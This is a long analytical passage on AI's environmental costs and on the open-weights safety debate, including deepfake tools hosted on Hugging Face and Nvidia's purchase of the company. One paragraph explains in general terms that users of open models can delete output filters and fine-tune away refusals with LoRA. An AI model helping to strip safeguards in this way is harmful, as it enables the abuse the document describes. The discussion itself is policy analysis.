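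The basic calculation leaves out the power servers draw while idle. PUE does not capture this, because it counts all electricity that reaches the computers as useful. Luccioni and her coauthors therefore measured Jean Zay in three states. Networking and cooling alone drew 27 kilowatts, switching on the servers added 64, and training BLOOM added 109 more. From these readings they estimated idle consumption at 256,646 kWh over the whole run. Their measurement replaces PUE, so applying both would count some of the overhead twice.

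They also estimated embodied emissions, which in their study meant the gases released in manufacturing the hardware, at about 2,500 kg for a server and at least 150 kg for a GPU. They spread these amounts over six years of use, with the machines busy 85% of the time, and assigned BLOOM a share based on the hours it used.

French electricity is unusually clean because most of it comes from nuclear power. The table shows the published figures next to a calculation for the same training run on a grid that emits 400 g/kWh.

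| Source of emissions | France, 57 g/kWh (tonnes) | Grid at 400 g/kWh (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation | 24.7 | 173 |
| Idle machines | 14.6 | 103 |
| Embodied emissions | 11.2 | 11 |
| Total | 50.5 | 287 |

The same model, trained on the same chips for the same time, would have emitted almost six times as much. Embodied emissions would stay the same because they depend on the factories' electricity, so their share of the total would fall from 22% to 4%. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) puts BLOOM's emissions at 220 tonnes, mainly because its general method assumes a different location and electricity mix.

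The grid is also the main reason BLOOM emitted less carbon than similar models. OPT, a Meta model of about the same size, took 324 MWh to train, less than BLOOM's 433, but emitted 70 tonnes to BLOOM's 25. GPT-3 used three times as much energy as BLOOM and emitted 20 times as much carbon. If a developer reports only emissions, a low figure may therefore reflect where the model was trained. To remove the effect of location, Meta's researchers recalculated the emissions of BLOOM and OPT using the average American carbon intensity of 385 g/kWh.

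The published total of 50.5 tonnes may be somewhat high. If the whole system drew 200 kilowatts throughout the 118 days of training, as it did in the measurements, it used about 568 MWh. Adding the separate estimates for computation and idle machines gives 690 MWh, probably because the chips' maximum power already includes what they draw when idle. With the lower figure, electricity would account for about 32 tonnes instead of 39. Luccioni and her coauthors said they were less interested in an exact number than in the relative size of each source.

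### What happens before and after the final run

BigScience trained several smaller models before settling on BLOOM's design. According to *BLOOM* (2022), the project's own paper on the model, the final training run produced about 37% of the emissions from the project's computing, and the rest came from other training runs, tests and similar work.

The final training run can be a small part of a large company's computing. *The Global Landscape of Environmental AI Regulation* (Ebert, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2026), which Luccioni co-wrote, cites an estimate that final training runs accounted for only 5.7% of OpenAI's spending on computation in 2024, while research and development accounted for 64.5%.

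*From Cradle to Cloud* (2026) reviews 61 works on AI's environmental impact published from 2019 to 2025. It divides the life of an AI system into eight stages and counts how many of the works examined each one.

| Stage | Works that examined it |
|---|---|
| Making the hardware | 20 |
| Building and running data centers | 25 |
| Collecting and preparing data | 5 |
| Experiments before the final run | 8 |
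| Final training run | 31 |
| Adapting the trained model | 0 |
| Using the model | 36 |
| Disposing of the hardware | 8 |

The most striking result is that none of the 61 works separately measured the stage after the main training run, in which developers train a model to follow instructions, refuse some requests and solve problems in steps. This stage accounts for much of the difference between a raw language model and a commercial assistant.

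*From Cradle to Cloud* argues that leaving out experiments can understate a footprint by "several orders of magnitude", meaning hundreds of times or more. The figures here suggest a smaller error. BigScience's total computing emissions were less than three times those of its final run, and OpenAI's research spending was about 11 times its spending on final runs. Even so, the final run alone is a poor guide to the total emissions or spending involved in developing a model.

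Carbon is also only one kind of damage. Fewer than a fifth of the reviewed works reported water use, though one study estimated that training GPT-3 may have evaporated about 700,000 liters in Microsoft's American data centers. Cutting carbon can increase water use, because in some places solar power makes electricity cleanest during the day, when cooling computers takes more water than at night. *More than Carbon* (Falk, Ekchajzer and colleagues, 2025), which Luccioni also co-wrote, assessed AI training on Nvidia's A100 chips in 16 categories of environmental impact. *From Cradle to Cloud* reports that, in such studies, electricity causes most of the climate damage, while making and discarding the hardware causes most of the toxic pollution and mineral depletion.

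*Stochastic Parrots* claims that environmental harm falls hardest on marginalized communities. The claim may well be right, but Luccioni's carbon figures do not test it, because a national average for carbon intensity cannot show who lives near a mine, a data center or a waste dump. *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that AI data centers are mostly in rich countries, while electronic waste disproportionately affects poor ones. It adds that technical research almost entirely ignores who bears the burdens and who benefits.

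### Energy per answer

Developers train a model once, but people may then run it billions of times, which is called inference. When Luccioni and her coauthors ran BLOOM as an online service for about 18 days, it answered 230,768 requests and used 914 kWh, or about 4 watt-hours per request. About 75% of the electricity went to keeping the model in memory, ready for the next request.

Luccioni, Jernite and Strubell (2023) measured inference much more widely in *Power Hungry Processing*, testing 80 models built for a single task and eight built for several. For each of ten tasks, they chose the eight most downloaded suitable models on Hugging Face and ran 1,000 queries from each of three datasets, repeating every set ten times. CodeCarbon, a program Luccioni helped write, recorded the electricity used. The table shows averages for the single-task models.

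| Task | Energy for 1,000 queries (kWh) |
|---|---|
| Sorting texts into categories | 0.002 |
| Finding an answer in a passage | 0.003 |
| Filling in a missing word | 0.003 |
| Labeling words, such as names | 0.004 |
| Sorting images into categories | 0.007 |
| Locating objects in an image | 0.038 |
| Generating text | 0.047 |
| Summarizing text | 0.049 |
| Describing an image | 0.063 |
| Generating an image | 2.907 |

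On average, generating an image took more than 1,400 times as much energy as sorting a text, and about 60 times as much as generating text. A model that sorts reviews only has to choose between "positive" and "negative", while an image generator must produce a grid of pixels. Energy use varied widely among image models. The median was 1.35 kWh per 1,000 images, while the least efficient model used 11.49 kWh, or about half a smartphone charge per image.

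Luccioni, Jernite and Strubell considered their most important finding to be that a general-purpose model usually needs far more energy than a specialized one to do the same simple job. For 1,000 judgments of whether a text was positive or negative, a small specialized model emitted 0.32 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent, while the general model BLOOMz-7B emitted 4.67 grams, almost 15 times as much. The general models were more accurate on average at classifying texts, so the extra energy was not always wasted. But the researchers saw no convincing evidence that companies needed general models for well-defined jobs such as web search and navigation.

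The comparisons between tasks are more reliable than the absolute figures. The researchers sent queries one at a time, while a busy commercial service can process many together and use less energy on each. Their readings also include the idle power of other GPUs in the same machine. On the other hand, their text generators wrote only ten tokens (words or parts of words) per query, which is much shorter than the answer a chatbot usually gives.

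They also calculated when using a model overtakes training it. BLOOMz-7B had taken 59,257 kWh to train and adapt, and each query used about 0.0001 kWh:

59,257 ÷ 0.0001 = about 593 million queries

A service with 10 million queries a day would reach that number in two months. For a model that few people use, training still takes more energy than answering queries. In *Position*, Fernandez, Na and colleagues (2026) argue that measuring one training run or one query is no longer enough, because building and running a modern system involves too many other steps. Emma Strubell co-wrote both this paper and *Power Hungry Processing*.

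### AI Energy Score and reasoning models

The AI Energy Score, launched in Paris in February 2025, turns such measurements into a label like the one on a refrigerator. *Toward Sustainable Generative AI* (2025), a review, credits the public ranking to seven people, including Luccioni, Gamazaychikov, Jernite and Mitchell. Testers run models on identical GPUs with the same standard inputs for a task, so a developer cannot get a better score by choosing easy questions or newer chips. Each model then receives one to five stars. The stars rate only energy use, so a buyer still has to find out whether the model does the job well.

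In December 2025 the project added reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. Ebert and colleagues report that these used 30 times as much energy on average as models without reasoning. Some used 150 to 700 times as much as the models they were based on. The paper later omits the word "some", which makes the higher range seem to apply to reasoning models in general. The average of 30 times is the better figure to quote.

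Most of the increase comes from longer answers. Reasoning models produced 300 to 800 times as many tokens as equivalent models without reasoning. If a reasoning model writes 3,000 tokens, an answer 300 times shorter has ten tokens, or only a few words. The largest ratios therefore compare a long written solution with a very brief reply, and are of little use for assessing hard problems that the brief reply would get wrong.

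The project's widest gap in efficiency, a factor of 342,822, is between models that do different jobs, as the paper acknowledges. A more useful finding is that the energy used by reasoning models has little to do with their size. This complicates the advice in Luccioni's 2025 TED talk to prefer small models, because a small model that reasons at length may use more electricity than a larger one that answers directly.

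Participation is voluntary, and *From Cradle to Cloud* describes the score as limited to open-source models. The best public comparisons therefore cover models that anyone can download and test, but not some of the most popular commercial products.

### What companies disclose

Luccioni's 2025 paper *Misinformation by Omission* is about this secrecy and calls for more environmental transparency. According to *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (2026), an analysis by Luccioni and others found that 84% of the use of leading language models was of models with no environmental disclosure.

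In 2025 Google published one of the few figures from a large company, reporting that the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours. Mistral, a French AI company, commissioned a study of one of its models from the consultancy Carbone 4, with support from France's environment agency. Carbone 4's *A New Milestone for Environmental Transparency in Generative AI* describes the results as the first audited ones of this kind released by a major AI company.

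Ebert and colleagues complain that Google and Mistral did not say how many queries they handle or what a typical one looks like. A median is the middle value, so it doesn't show how much energy the largest queries use. If 90% of prompts used 0.24 watt-hours and the other 10% used 18 (an outside estimate for a medium-length prompt to OpenAI's GPT-5), the median would be 0.24 watt-hours, but the average would be about 2, or about eight times as high.

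Without the companies' totals, outside estimates of electricity use can differ widely. Ebert and colleagues combine the estimate of 18 watt-hours per request with a report that ChatGPT handles 2.5 billion requests a day, which gives about 16 TWh a year, as much as 1.6 million American homes use. At Google's 0.24 watt-hours, the same number of requests would use as much as about 21,000 homes. Only OpenAI could say where between these figures its actual use falls. The first is probably too high, because it treats every request as a medium-length prompt to a reasoning model, and the second assumes that OpenAI's prompts resemble Google's.

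*Power Hungry Processing* cites estimates that data centers used 1–1.3% of the world's electricity in 2022 and produced about 1% of energy-related greenhouse gas emissions. These figures do not establish AI's share, because they also include video streaming, online storage and all other computing, and they predate most of the growth in generative AI.

### Cheaper queries and rising totals

*From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects*, by Luccioni, Strubell and the scholar Kate Crawford, answers the argument companies can make that their models become more efficient every year. It discusses the Jevons paradox, named after the Victorian economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal. The engines became cheaper to run, so people used them for more work. Similarly, if a company halves the energy used per query, its total energy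 use still rises if people make more than twice as many queries.

Google said in 2009 that a search used about 0.3 watt-hours, when people made an estimated 792 billion searches a year. The estimate for 2025 is about 5 trillion. Ebert and colleagues calculate that total energy use would have risen sixfold if every search in 2025 used Gemini. Multiplying their figures gives about a fivefold increase, since each query would use 20% less energy than a search did in 2009.

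The growth in searches between 2009 and 2025 is not evidence of a rebound, because many more people were online in 2025 and would have searched more whatever the energy cost. To find a rebound, researchers would have to show that people or companies use AI more because it has become cheaper. Ebert and colleagues say that the size of the effect is hard to prove without more data from companies, but another of their examples suggests a rebound. Coca-Cola's marketing department reportedly generated 70,000 trial videos for a Christmas advertisement in 2025, a number that would have been unaffordable with actors and a film crew.

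### What the law requires

Ebert and colleagues compared environmental rules for AI in Europe, the United States, China, Japan and elsewhere, and found that most apply to data centers as a whole. These rules treat a data center running efficient searches the same as one running reasoning models if both use the same amount of electricity. Only the European Union requires developers to report the energy used by particular models, and its rules mainly cover training. *The unsuitability of existing regulations to reach sustainable AI* (2026) also calls the omission of inference from the EU AI Act a loophole. Developers report energy use to authorities that must keep the information confidential, so researchers and customers do not see it.

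Other governments require less. *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) found that only six of 36 national frameworks on AI's environmental impact had any legal force.

Ebert and colleagues want AI companies to publish their annual energy use, emissions and water use, along with the number of queries, the variation in energy per query and the location of the computers. Annual totals would let customers compare products, and the other details would help outsiders check the totals. The paper argues that these disclosures would not reveal trade secrets, because a model's energy use depends on too many unknown factors for a rival to work out its design. This argument is persuasive for energy per query but less so for the number of queries, which would reveal demand for a product to competitors. Ebert and colleagues acknowledge that companies may consider such details commercially sensitive.

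The paper also recommends that regulators require energy labels on AI products and names the AI Energy Score as a promising basis. Under its proposal, platforms that host open models, including Hugging Face, would also have to show the score. Luccioni and Gamazaychikov helped create the score, so they were recommending that governments adopt their own work. Their experience is a good reason to listen to them, but regulators should still compare the score with other methods.

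In France, researchers have continued the work done on BLOOM. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) studies a newer French model trained on Jean Zay. Anne-Laure Ligozat, who worked on the BLOOM estimate, helps direct an observatory on AI's environmental footprint at the École normale supérieure in Paris. In spring 2026, the observatory published policy proposals by Lenoir, Valdivia and colleagues in *Beyond the Energy Efficiency Directive* (2026). That same spring, Arcep, the French telecommunications regulator, released *Generative AI* (2026), a report on the technology's environmental effects.

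### Is one query too small to matter?

A common objection to this research is that an ordinary query uses very little energy. The average American household uses about 29 kWh of electricity a day. Someone who sends 100 typical Gemini prompts adds 0.024 kWh, or less than 0.1%. For that person, almost any change to heating or travel would do more to fight climate change than giving up AI.

The objection is right about individuals who ask short questions. It is weaker for heavy users of reasoning models, since 100 prompts at 18 watt-hours each would add 6% to the household's electricity. It also does not apply to the people whose decisions Luccioni most wants to influence. A search company that adds AI answers to every results page affects trillions of queries with one decision, and users may have no simple way to turn the answers off. Ebert and colleagues therefore propose a right to turn such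 features off.

Low national totals and per-query averages can also hide local problems. A data center takes its electricity and water from one place, where it may compete with residents for both. Opponents of a particular data center need local figures, which companies' per-prompt disclosures do not provide.

None of this shows that AI's emissions exceed its benefits. Models can help plan electricity grids or reduce waste in industry, and Luccioni and her coauthors acknowledged in their BLOOM paper that they had left out such indirect effects. A fair account would subtract the emissions AI prevents and add those from new activity it encourages, such as advertising that leads people to buy more. Nobody has the data to do this for the whole industry.

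### Measurable harms and uncertain catastrophes

People who prioritize the risk of extinction can accept all these measurements and still object to the priority Luccioni gives them. Researchers know BLOOM's emissions much better than they know the chance of losing control of an AI system, but that does not show that the emissions are the greater harm. People who study only the harms they can measure may overlook larger ones.

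The objection defeats any argument that emissions should come first because they are certain. Luccioni's figures cannot be used to rank the two dangers because they do not measure the risk of extinction. They also do not show that AI is a leading cause of climate change, since all data centers together produced about 1% of energy-related emissions in 2022. That share could grow substantially, but so could AI's capabilities, so both sides can appeal to future growth.

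Being able to measure AI's emissions gives governments a reason to act on them. An official can require a company to report its electricity use and check a year later whether it has fallen. Nobody can check the probability of extinction this way. A modest effort that reliably reduces a known harm can be worthwhile even if a larger danger exists, especially when it needs little money and different people from those working on the larger danger. Energy labels for AI would probably divert almost no people or money from research on controlling it.

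Energy records might help with that control. A company that trains a powerful model in secret still needs a great deal of electricity. If regulators regularly received figures for research computing as well as for public products, they could ask what the company was training when they saw an unexplained jump. The figures would not show whether the model was dangerous, and a company could hide a jump by becoming more efficient or spreading the work among several data centers. But the figures would cover the stage before release, when model cards do not yet exist.

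### Luccioni's move to Sustainable AI Group

Luccioni's work at Hugging Face was mostly public and relied on models that were easy to obtain on the company's platform. She writes on her website that Sustainable AI Group serves businesses instead.

Such clients could have influence that academic papers lack, because a supplier that ignores researchers may still answer a customer. A bank or retailer that spends heavily on AI can ask its suppliers for energy figures before signing a contract, and if enough buyers did this, suppliers might disclose more without a new law. Buyers might also learn that a small specialized model would do a job they now pay a general one to do, and the savings would appeal even to firms with no interest in the climate.

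The figures may stay private if a supplier will share them only in confidence or a client does not want its own emissions published. Outsiders could check the BLOOM estimate because the researchers released their code and data, but they could not check a confidential report.

The firm also gives Luccioni a financial interest in the demand for environmental measurement. The kind of law she and Gamazaychikov proposed in *The Global Landscape of Environmental AI Regulation* could bring the firm customers. Critics saw the same sort of interest, on a much larger scale, behind AI executives' warnings of extinction. In both cases, the right response is to check the evidence. Luccioni's published measurements are easier to check than most because other researchers can repeat them.

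## Open weights as a safety policy, and the objections to it

Luccioni and her colleagues could measure the energy use of dozens of models because anyone can download them from Hugging Face. Delangue concludes more broadly from this kind of access that publishing a model's weights makes AI safer. Many people who fear that AI could cause human extinction conclude the opposite, because a developer cannot recall a dangerous model after publishing it.

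### The case for publishing weights

Published weights let outsiders inspect a model. A researcher who has them can rerun the developer's tests, examine the calculations behind an answer and give other researchers an identical copy to check. Explaining a bias may still require the training data. The owner of a closed model may change it or close a researcher's account in the middle of a study.

Openness may also help people find and repair faults, as it does in software. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) describes how Meta put a demonstration of its language model Galactica online and withdrew it within three days, after members of the public pointed out risks such as disinformation. They needed only the online demonstration to find these faults, but open weights matter more for repair because they let outsiders retrain the model instead of waiting for the company.

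However, a repaired model is a new file, and the old one stays in circulation. People who use ordinary software install a patch because the security hole endangers them. A criminal who has a model that writes malware has no reason to replace it with a safer version.

Huang argued that open models give defenders an "asymmetric advantage", because more people may be protecting systems than attacking them, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia to acquire Hugging Face for $12.9 billion*. Hugging Face used an open model in its response to the July 2026 attack. Huang's argument works better for a shared defensive tool that thousands of people can improve than for a small hospital or town council, which has to fix its own systems before a single attacker gets in.

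Open weights also make users less dependent on a few companies. The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026) mentions that OpenAI decided to end the coding tool Cursor's access to its models in November 2026, after SpaceX bought Cursor's parent company. A business that had downloaded an open model could have kept using it even if the model's developer objected to the business's new owner.

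Delangue made the broadest version of this argument in June 2026, when he said that "concentration of power is the biggest risk in AI" (quoted in Lilly, 2026, *It's Official*). Solaiman had explained a similar worry in a paper three years earlier. Large companies have the data, computers and customers they need to build powerful systems, so they influence how the systems behave and what the field studies. Most are in Western countries but sell their systems worldwide, which can impose one region's values on everyone else. They can also punish dissent. Mitchell, whom Google had fired, commented on a draft of that paper.

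Publishing weights spreads only part of this power. A university that downloads a model still lacks the chips and money to train the next one, and may not have the computers to run the largest models. The company that trained the model also chose its data and goals, and can stop publishing at any time.

### What the rejection of extinction scenarios adds

The most serious reason to keep weights private is the fear that someone could use a model to cause a catastrophe. Delangue puts the probability of an existential catastrophe close to zero. If he is right, governments only have to weigh the benefits of openness against smaller harms, which makes publishing most models much easier to justify.

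A model can help people do severe harm without threatening humanity. For example, it can help a gang shut down a hospital's computers or a schoolboy make sexual images of a classmate. So someone who rejects extinction scenarios and cares most about present harms still has to ask whom a particular release will hurt.

Someone can take catastrophic risks seriously and also fear concentration of power as much as Delangue does. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) warns that more capable systems could enable cyberattacks and the development of biological weapons, but he objects to a handful of private companies deciding who can work on the most advanced AI. He rejects "openness at all costs" and proposes a research commons with enough resources to compete with those companies. This could let many groups study a powerful model on shared computers without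 releasing its weights to everyone.

Angelo (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort* that even Amodei, whose company keeps its models closed, has expressed discomfort with how quickly, and almost by accident, power has become concentrated in the AI industry. Delangue shares this worry but disagrees with Amodei about the remedy.

*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, from the newsletter Governing Transformative AI, goes further and treats concentration of power as a possible extreme risk in itself, because it could leave most people permanently powerless. Such a permanent loss could count as an existential catastrophe even if nobody died. Delangue's two claims are therefore consistent only if he expects any concentration of power to be temporary, or if his estimate covers only disasters such as extinction.

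### Solaiman's gradient of release

Solaiman's paper, which Hugging Face funded, replaces the choice between open and closed with six levels of access. She based them on generative AI systems released from 2018 to 2022.

| Level | What outsiders get | What the developer still controls | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Only what the developer chooses to show | Everything | Google's image generator Imagen |
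| Gradual or staged | More of the system over time | The timing of each stage | OpenAI's GPT-2 |
| Hosted | Answers through a website or app | Filters, limits and user accounts | The image generator Midjourney |
| Cloud or API | A connection for other software, sometimes with retraining | Monitoring, limits and access | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights, but not every other component | Little after the download | Meta's OPT |
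| Fully open | Weights, data, code and documentation | Almost nothing | BLOOM |

Outsiders can audit and study a system more thoroughly the further down the table it is, but the developer has less control over misuse. Solaiman warns that releasing a system without considering the ethics can also cause harm, from bias to deliberate misuse, and she does not say that every system should be fully open.

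The levels do not form a single scale, because staged release is a timetable that a company could use to move a model from any level to the next. OpenAI published GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months while it and outside partners studied the risks. Stability AI tried something similar with the image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, giving people hosted access first, but someone leaked the weights after 12 days. The top level is also less strict in practice than its definition. Solaiman says that developers cannot gate a fully open system, but she puts BLOOM at that level even though BigScience gave access to its training data only to people who accepted an ethical charter.

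Gating, or choosing who gets access, works best for a hosted system, because the developer can withdraw permission. A developer who gates a download on Hugging Face cannot stop an approved user from sending the file to someone else. Solaiman calls gating unreliable for downloadable models, though she thinks it still creates a useful barrier. Gating also lets the developer decide who may use the system, so it does not remove the concentration of power that openness should reduce.

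People can use the framework to describe a proposed release precisely, but not to determine which level of release is safe for a given model. Solaiman acknowledges that there is no clear standard for deciding when a system is safe enough for broad release.

### Why some people want weights kept private

Nobody can take back published weights. This matters most for dangers that testers missed, because the developer learns about them only when it is too late to restrict access.

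Users can also remove the safeguards. A filter that checks a model's output is often a separate program, which anyone running the model on their own computer can delete. A model's habit of refusing harmful requests lies in the weights themselves, but users can train it away with examples of the answers they want. They don't have to retrain the whole model. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves each large table of weights, W, unchanged and adds a correction made by multiplying two much smaller tables, B and A:

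W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, together they contain 65,536, or 256 times fewer. Training B and A therefore takes far less computing power than training W, and the resulting file is easy to share. The same method lets a university adapt a model to a neglected language, so a rule against it would also stop much of the work that open weights make possible.

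Closed models are not safe from misuse either. Solaiman points out that people can attack a system even if they can only send it queries. With a closed model, though, the developer can respond to the attack on every user's behalf.

Open models are also only months behind closed ones, according to a May 2026 estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported a similarly short lag in July. Solaiman found that from 2018 to 2022, developers usually published small language models and kept the most powerful ones closed. With such a short lag, that pattern now gives little protection. If a closed model becomes good at breaking into computer networks, a downloadable model may have the same ability before defenders are prepared.

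Supporters of open weights can also cite the short lag. One company achieves little by withholding a model if a competitor, perhaps in another country, will soon publish something equivalent. A delay could still be useful if software makers used it to fix the weaknesses the closed model had found. But a staged release as slow as GPT-2's could take up most or all of the lag, and the next closed model would be available by then. Estimates of the lag also depend on which tests the researchers chose, because a model that catches up on a public test may remain behind in practical work.

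### Marginal risk

Supporters of open weights often answer these objections with the idea of marginal risk, the extra danger a released model adds beyond what existing tools and information already allow. A model that repeats a chemistry textbook adds little danger if anyone can borrow the textbook. To apply the test, an investigator needs to:

1. specify the misuse and who might attempt it
2. find out what those people can already do without the model
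3. estimate how much easier, cheaper or more effective the model would make it
4. consider how well existing defenses would cope and whether they could improve

Sexual images of real people are a good example. People could make them with photo-editing software long before generative AI, but a convincing result took skill and time. After Stable Diffusion's release in August 2022, people with little technical knowledge could make photorealistic images quickly. ActiveFence, which monitors online abuse, estimated that discussion threads about creating such images of private individuals rose by 400% between 2022 and 2023. This doesn't prove an equal rise in images, and part of the increase may reflect general interest in AI. But the defenses were weak, since a victim usually learns of an image only after someone has shared it. The marginal risk of releasing an unrestricted image model in 2022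 was therefore large.

The answer is different for a LoRA published today that makes an existing pornographic image model imitate one particular actress. Thousands of similar files already exist, so another one adds little to the overall ability to make such images. But people who want such images of this actress may now be able to download the file instead of collecting photographs and training a model themselves. An investigator who looks only at the overall risk will miss most of the harm to her.

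The test also has a problem with repeated releases, because each published model becomes one of the existing tools used to judge the next. Suppose ten models come out in succession and each makes a certain attack 5% more likely. No single release looks alarming, but together they raise the probability by 63%:

1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63

A government that uses the test should therefore also compare the current danger with the danger at a fixed past date. It should count the benefits too, since a model that slightly increases a risk may help defenders even more.

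### Sexual images of real people on Hugging Face

Nonconsensual sexual imagery is among the present harms that most concern critics of extinction warnings, and Hugging Face has hosted tools that produce it. The company's content policy forbids sexual content "created without explicit consent" and any sexual content involving minors. In 2024 a group of its executives condemned nonconsensual deepfake pornography in Teen Vogue.

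*Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) examined Hugging Face and Civitai, a site for sharing image models, and found more than 34,000 downloadable model variants intended to produce images of identifiable people, the vast majority of them on Civitai. Civitai then banned such models under pressure from payment processors, and users moved many of them to Hugging Face. 404 Media reported on the collection in July 2025 in *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Laufer and colleagues counted 1.86 million models on Hugging Face that year, so the 5,000 were only about 0.3% of the total, but a separate tool made them easy to search.

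More than a week later, the models were still available, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. One was explicitly for making sexual content with the likeness of a teenage-looking actress. Brigitte Tousignant, Hugging Face's head of communications, said its team was always working to identify content that broke the rules, and asked people to report it. She did not answer further questions about whether the company looked for such models itself. After Transformer sent a list of links, Hugging Face removed some of the models but did not ban the users who had uploaded most of them.

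In June 2026, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* found one user hosting more than a dozen LoRAs for making nude images of political figures, including members of Congress and a senior judge. None of the LoRAs had age restrictions, and Hugging Face did not respond to a request for comment before publication. Sharing nonconsensual sexual images is illegal in the United States and Britain, but neither country yet had a ban in effect on distributing the tools.

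These files could spread to other sites whatever Hugging Face did. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) looked instead at Spaces, the platform's applications that people can use in a web browser. The European nonprofit gave nine highly ranked image-editing Spaces an AI-generated picture of a woman and a simple request to show her topless, and seven did so. In a separate audit of nearly 500 Spaces, only 3% showed any sign of checking the images they produced.

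The researchers also created nonworking Spaces that recorded what visitors asked for. Over seven days they received more than 1,000 prompts and images, according to International Business Times UK's *Hugging Face Exposed as Hub for AI Deepfake Nudes*. AI Forensics reports its results as percentages of percentages, which work out as follows for every 1,000 requests:

| Type of request | Calculation | Number per 1,000 |
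|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 73% of all requests | 730 |
| To undress or sexualize a person | 83% of sexual requests | 606 |
| Involving an apparent minor | 6.7% of sexual requests | 49 |

These figures cover a few test pages over one week. One person may have sent many requests, and people whose requests had failed elsewhere may have tried these pages next. The figures don't measure what share of Hugging Face's users want such images, but they show that the demand was easy to find, even though the researchers had not advertised the pages as sexual tools.

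The results also weaken the defense that Hugging Face cannot recall a model from someone's laptop. A person using a Space has what Solaiman calls hosted access, the kind that gives the host the most control, and Hugging Face can take down a page on its own site. The risks of open weights therefore explain only part of the problem.

Two days after the report came out, Senator Maggie Hassan asked Delangue what safeguards Hugging Face had, in a letter from the Joint Economic Committee (2026). The letter refers to the company's reported replies to WIRED, in which it acknowledged a "gap" in some developers' use of safeguards and said it was working to close it, but also said that filtering prompts or scanning images across the whole platform was not technically possible. Hassan asked for details by August 20. Loupia (2026) reports in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* that France's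 High Commissioner for Children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the findings to the European Commission, the media regulator Arcom and Pharos, the police service for reporting illegal online content.

On August 5, AI Forensics announced a prototype that automatically tests Spaces and finds those that can produce such images. Testing an application is easier than checking every request users send it, so the prototype doesn't refute the company's statement. But a host can find an application that will undress a stranger in any photograph without solving the problem Solaiman noted in 2023, that filters may be unable to tell consensual from nonconsensual images. Hugging Face could test popular image-editing Spaces and suspend the ones that fail.

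Moderation also gives the platform power over what people can publish. 404 Media reported in *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi But Not of Biden* that the company removed models imitating the Chinese president's voice but left up similar ones of Joe Biden. People who worry about concentration of power have good reason to want clear rules and a way to appeal, but their concern is a weak reason to leave up sexual images or tools that the company's policy already forbids.

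Stricter moderation has worked at least once. Two AI safety experts reported in IEEE Spectrum that Stable Diffusion 1.5 had disappeared from Hugging Face, apparently because they had asked companies why they hosted models capable of producing child sexual abuse material. People who had already downloaded the model kept their copies, but newcomers had to look elsewhere.

Mitchell and her coauthors wrote in 2023 that responsibility lies with the builders of AI systems. Most of these tools came from Hugging Face's users, so the people who built and uploaded them bear the most direct responsibility. But the company runs the pages, ranks them and sets the rules. Its executives wrote in Teen Vogue that responsibility for deepfake pornography "lies with society as a whole", which is much vaguer than the standard Mitchell applied to other companies. The company had publicly condemned the harm a year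 before journalists found the models, so talk of extinction does not explain the slow response.

European law now puts more pressure on hosts. A ban on AI systems that generate nonconsensual sexual images took effect on December 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reports that the ban also covers services without sufficient protection against such misuse. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). A €35 million fine would be more than a quarter of Hugging Face's 2025 revenue. The Commission sent its first requests for information to Google, Apple and Meta, and its guidelines on how the ban applies are still drafts.

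### The sale to Nvidia

Hugging Face would lose business if governments stopped developers from publishing weights. Nvidia also benefits from open models, because every organization that runs its own model needs chips, and Nvidia would rather have thousands of customers than depend on a few large AI companies. In July 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, co-wrote an open letter in favor of open weights, whose signatories included Meta, Microsoft and IBM.

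On September 2, 2026, Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face in a deal it valued at $12,930,300,000. About $11.9 billion would go to stockholders, and up to about $1 billion in stock would encourage employees to stay, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia Confirms $13 Billion Deal To Acquire Open-Weight AI Platform Hugging Face*. The payment to stockholders is about 80 times Hugging Face's 2025 revenue, so Nvidia is paying mostly for future growth, or for the platform's position between the people who make models and those who use them.

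Delangue had turned Nvidia down the year before. Lilly describes that offer as a $500 million investment that would have valued Hugging Face at $7 billion. International Business Times calls it an offer to buy the whole company, which is less plausible because investors had valued Hugging Face at $4.5 billion in 2023. By summer 2026 Delangue had changed his mind. According to Hindustan Times, he told CNBC that Hugging Face had approached Huang because it needed more resources, scale and visibility.

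The sale is hard to reconcile with Delangue's warning about concentration. Nvidia has more than half the market for the GPUs that run AI in data centers, and it would also own the main site where people find open models. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) describes the purchase as part of a push to dominate the wider AI industry. Delangue could reply that it would be more dangerous for a few companies to own the only good models, and that Nvidia's money will help open models compete with them. That may be true, but it means accepting more concentration in chips and distribution to get less in models.

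In a filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission, Nvidia committed to keep the platform open, let users upload and download the models they choose, and continue supporting other companies' chips. Taha (2026), in *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face in $12.93 billion deal*, also reports a promise that developers will not have to use Nvidia hardware. But Nvidia could still favor its own products. Commenters quoted in The Indian Express pointed out that it could make models on the site run fastest on its chips. Rival chipmakers may also hesitate to test new products through a platform that their largest competitor owns.

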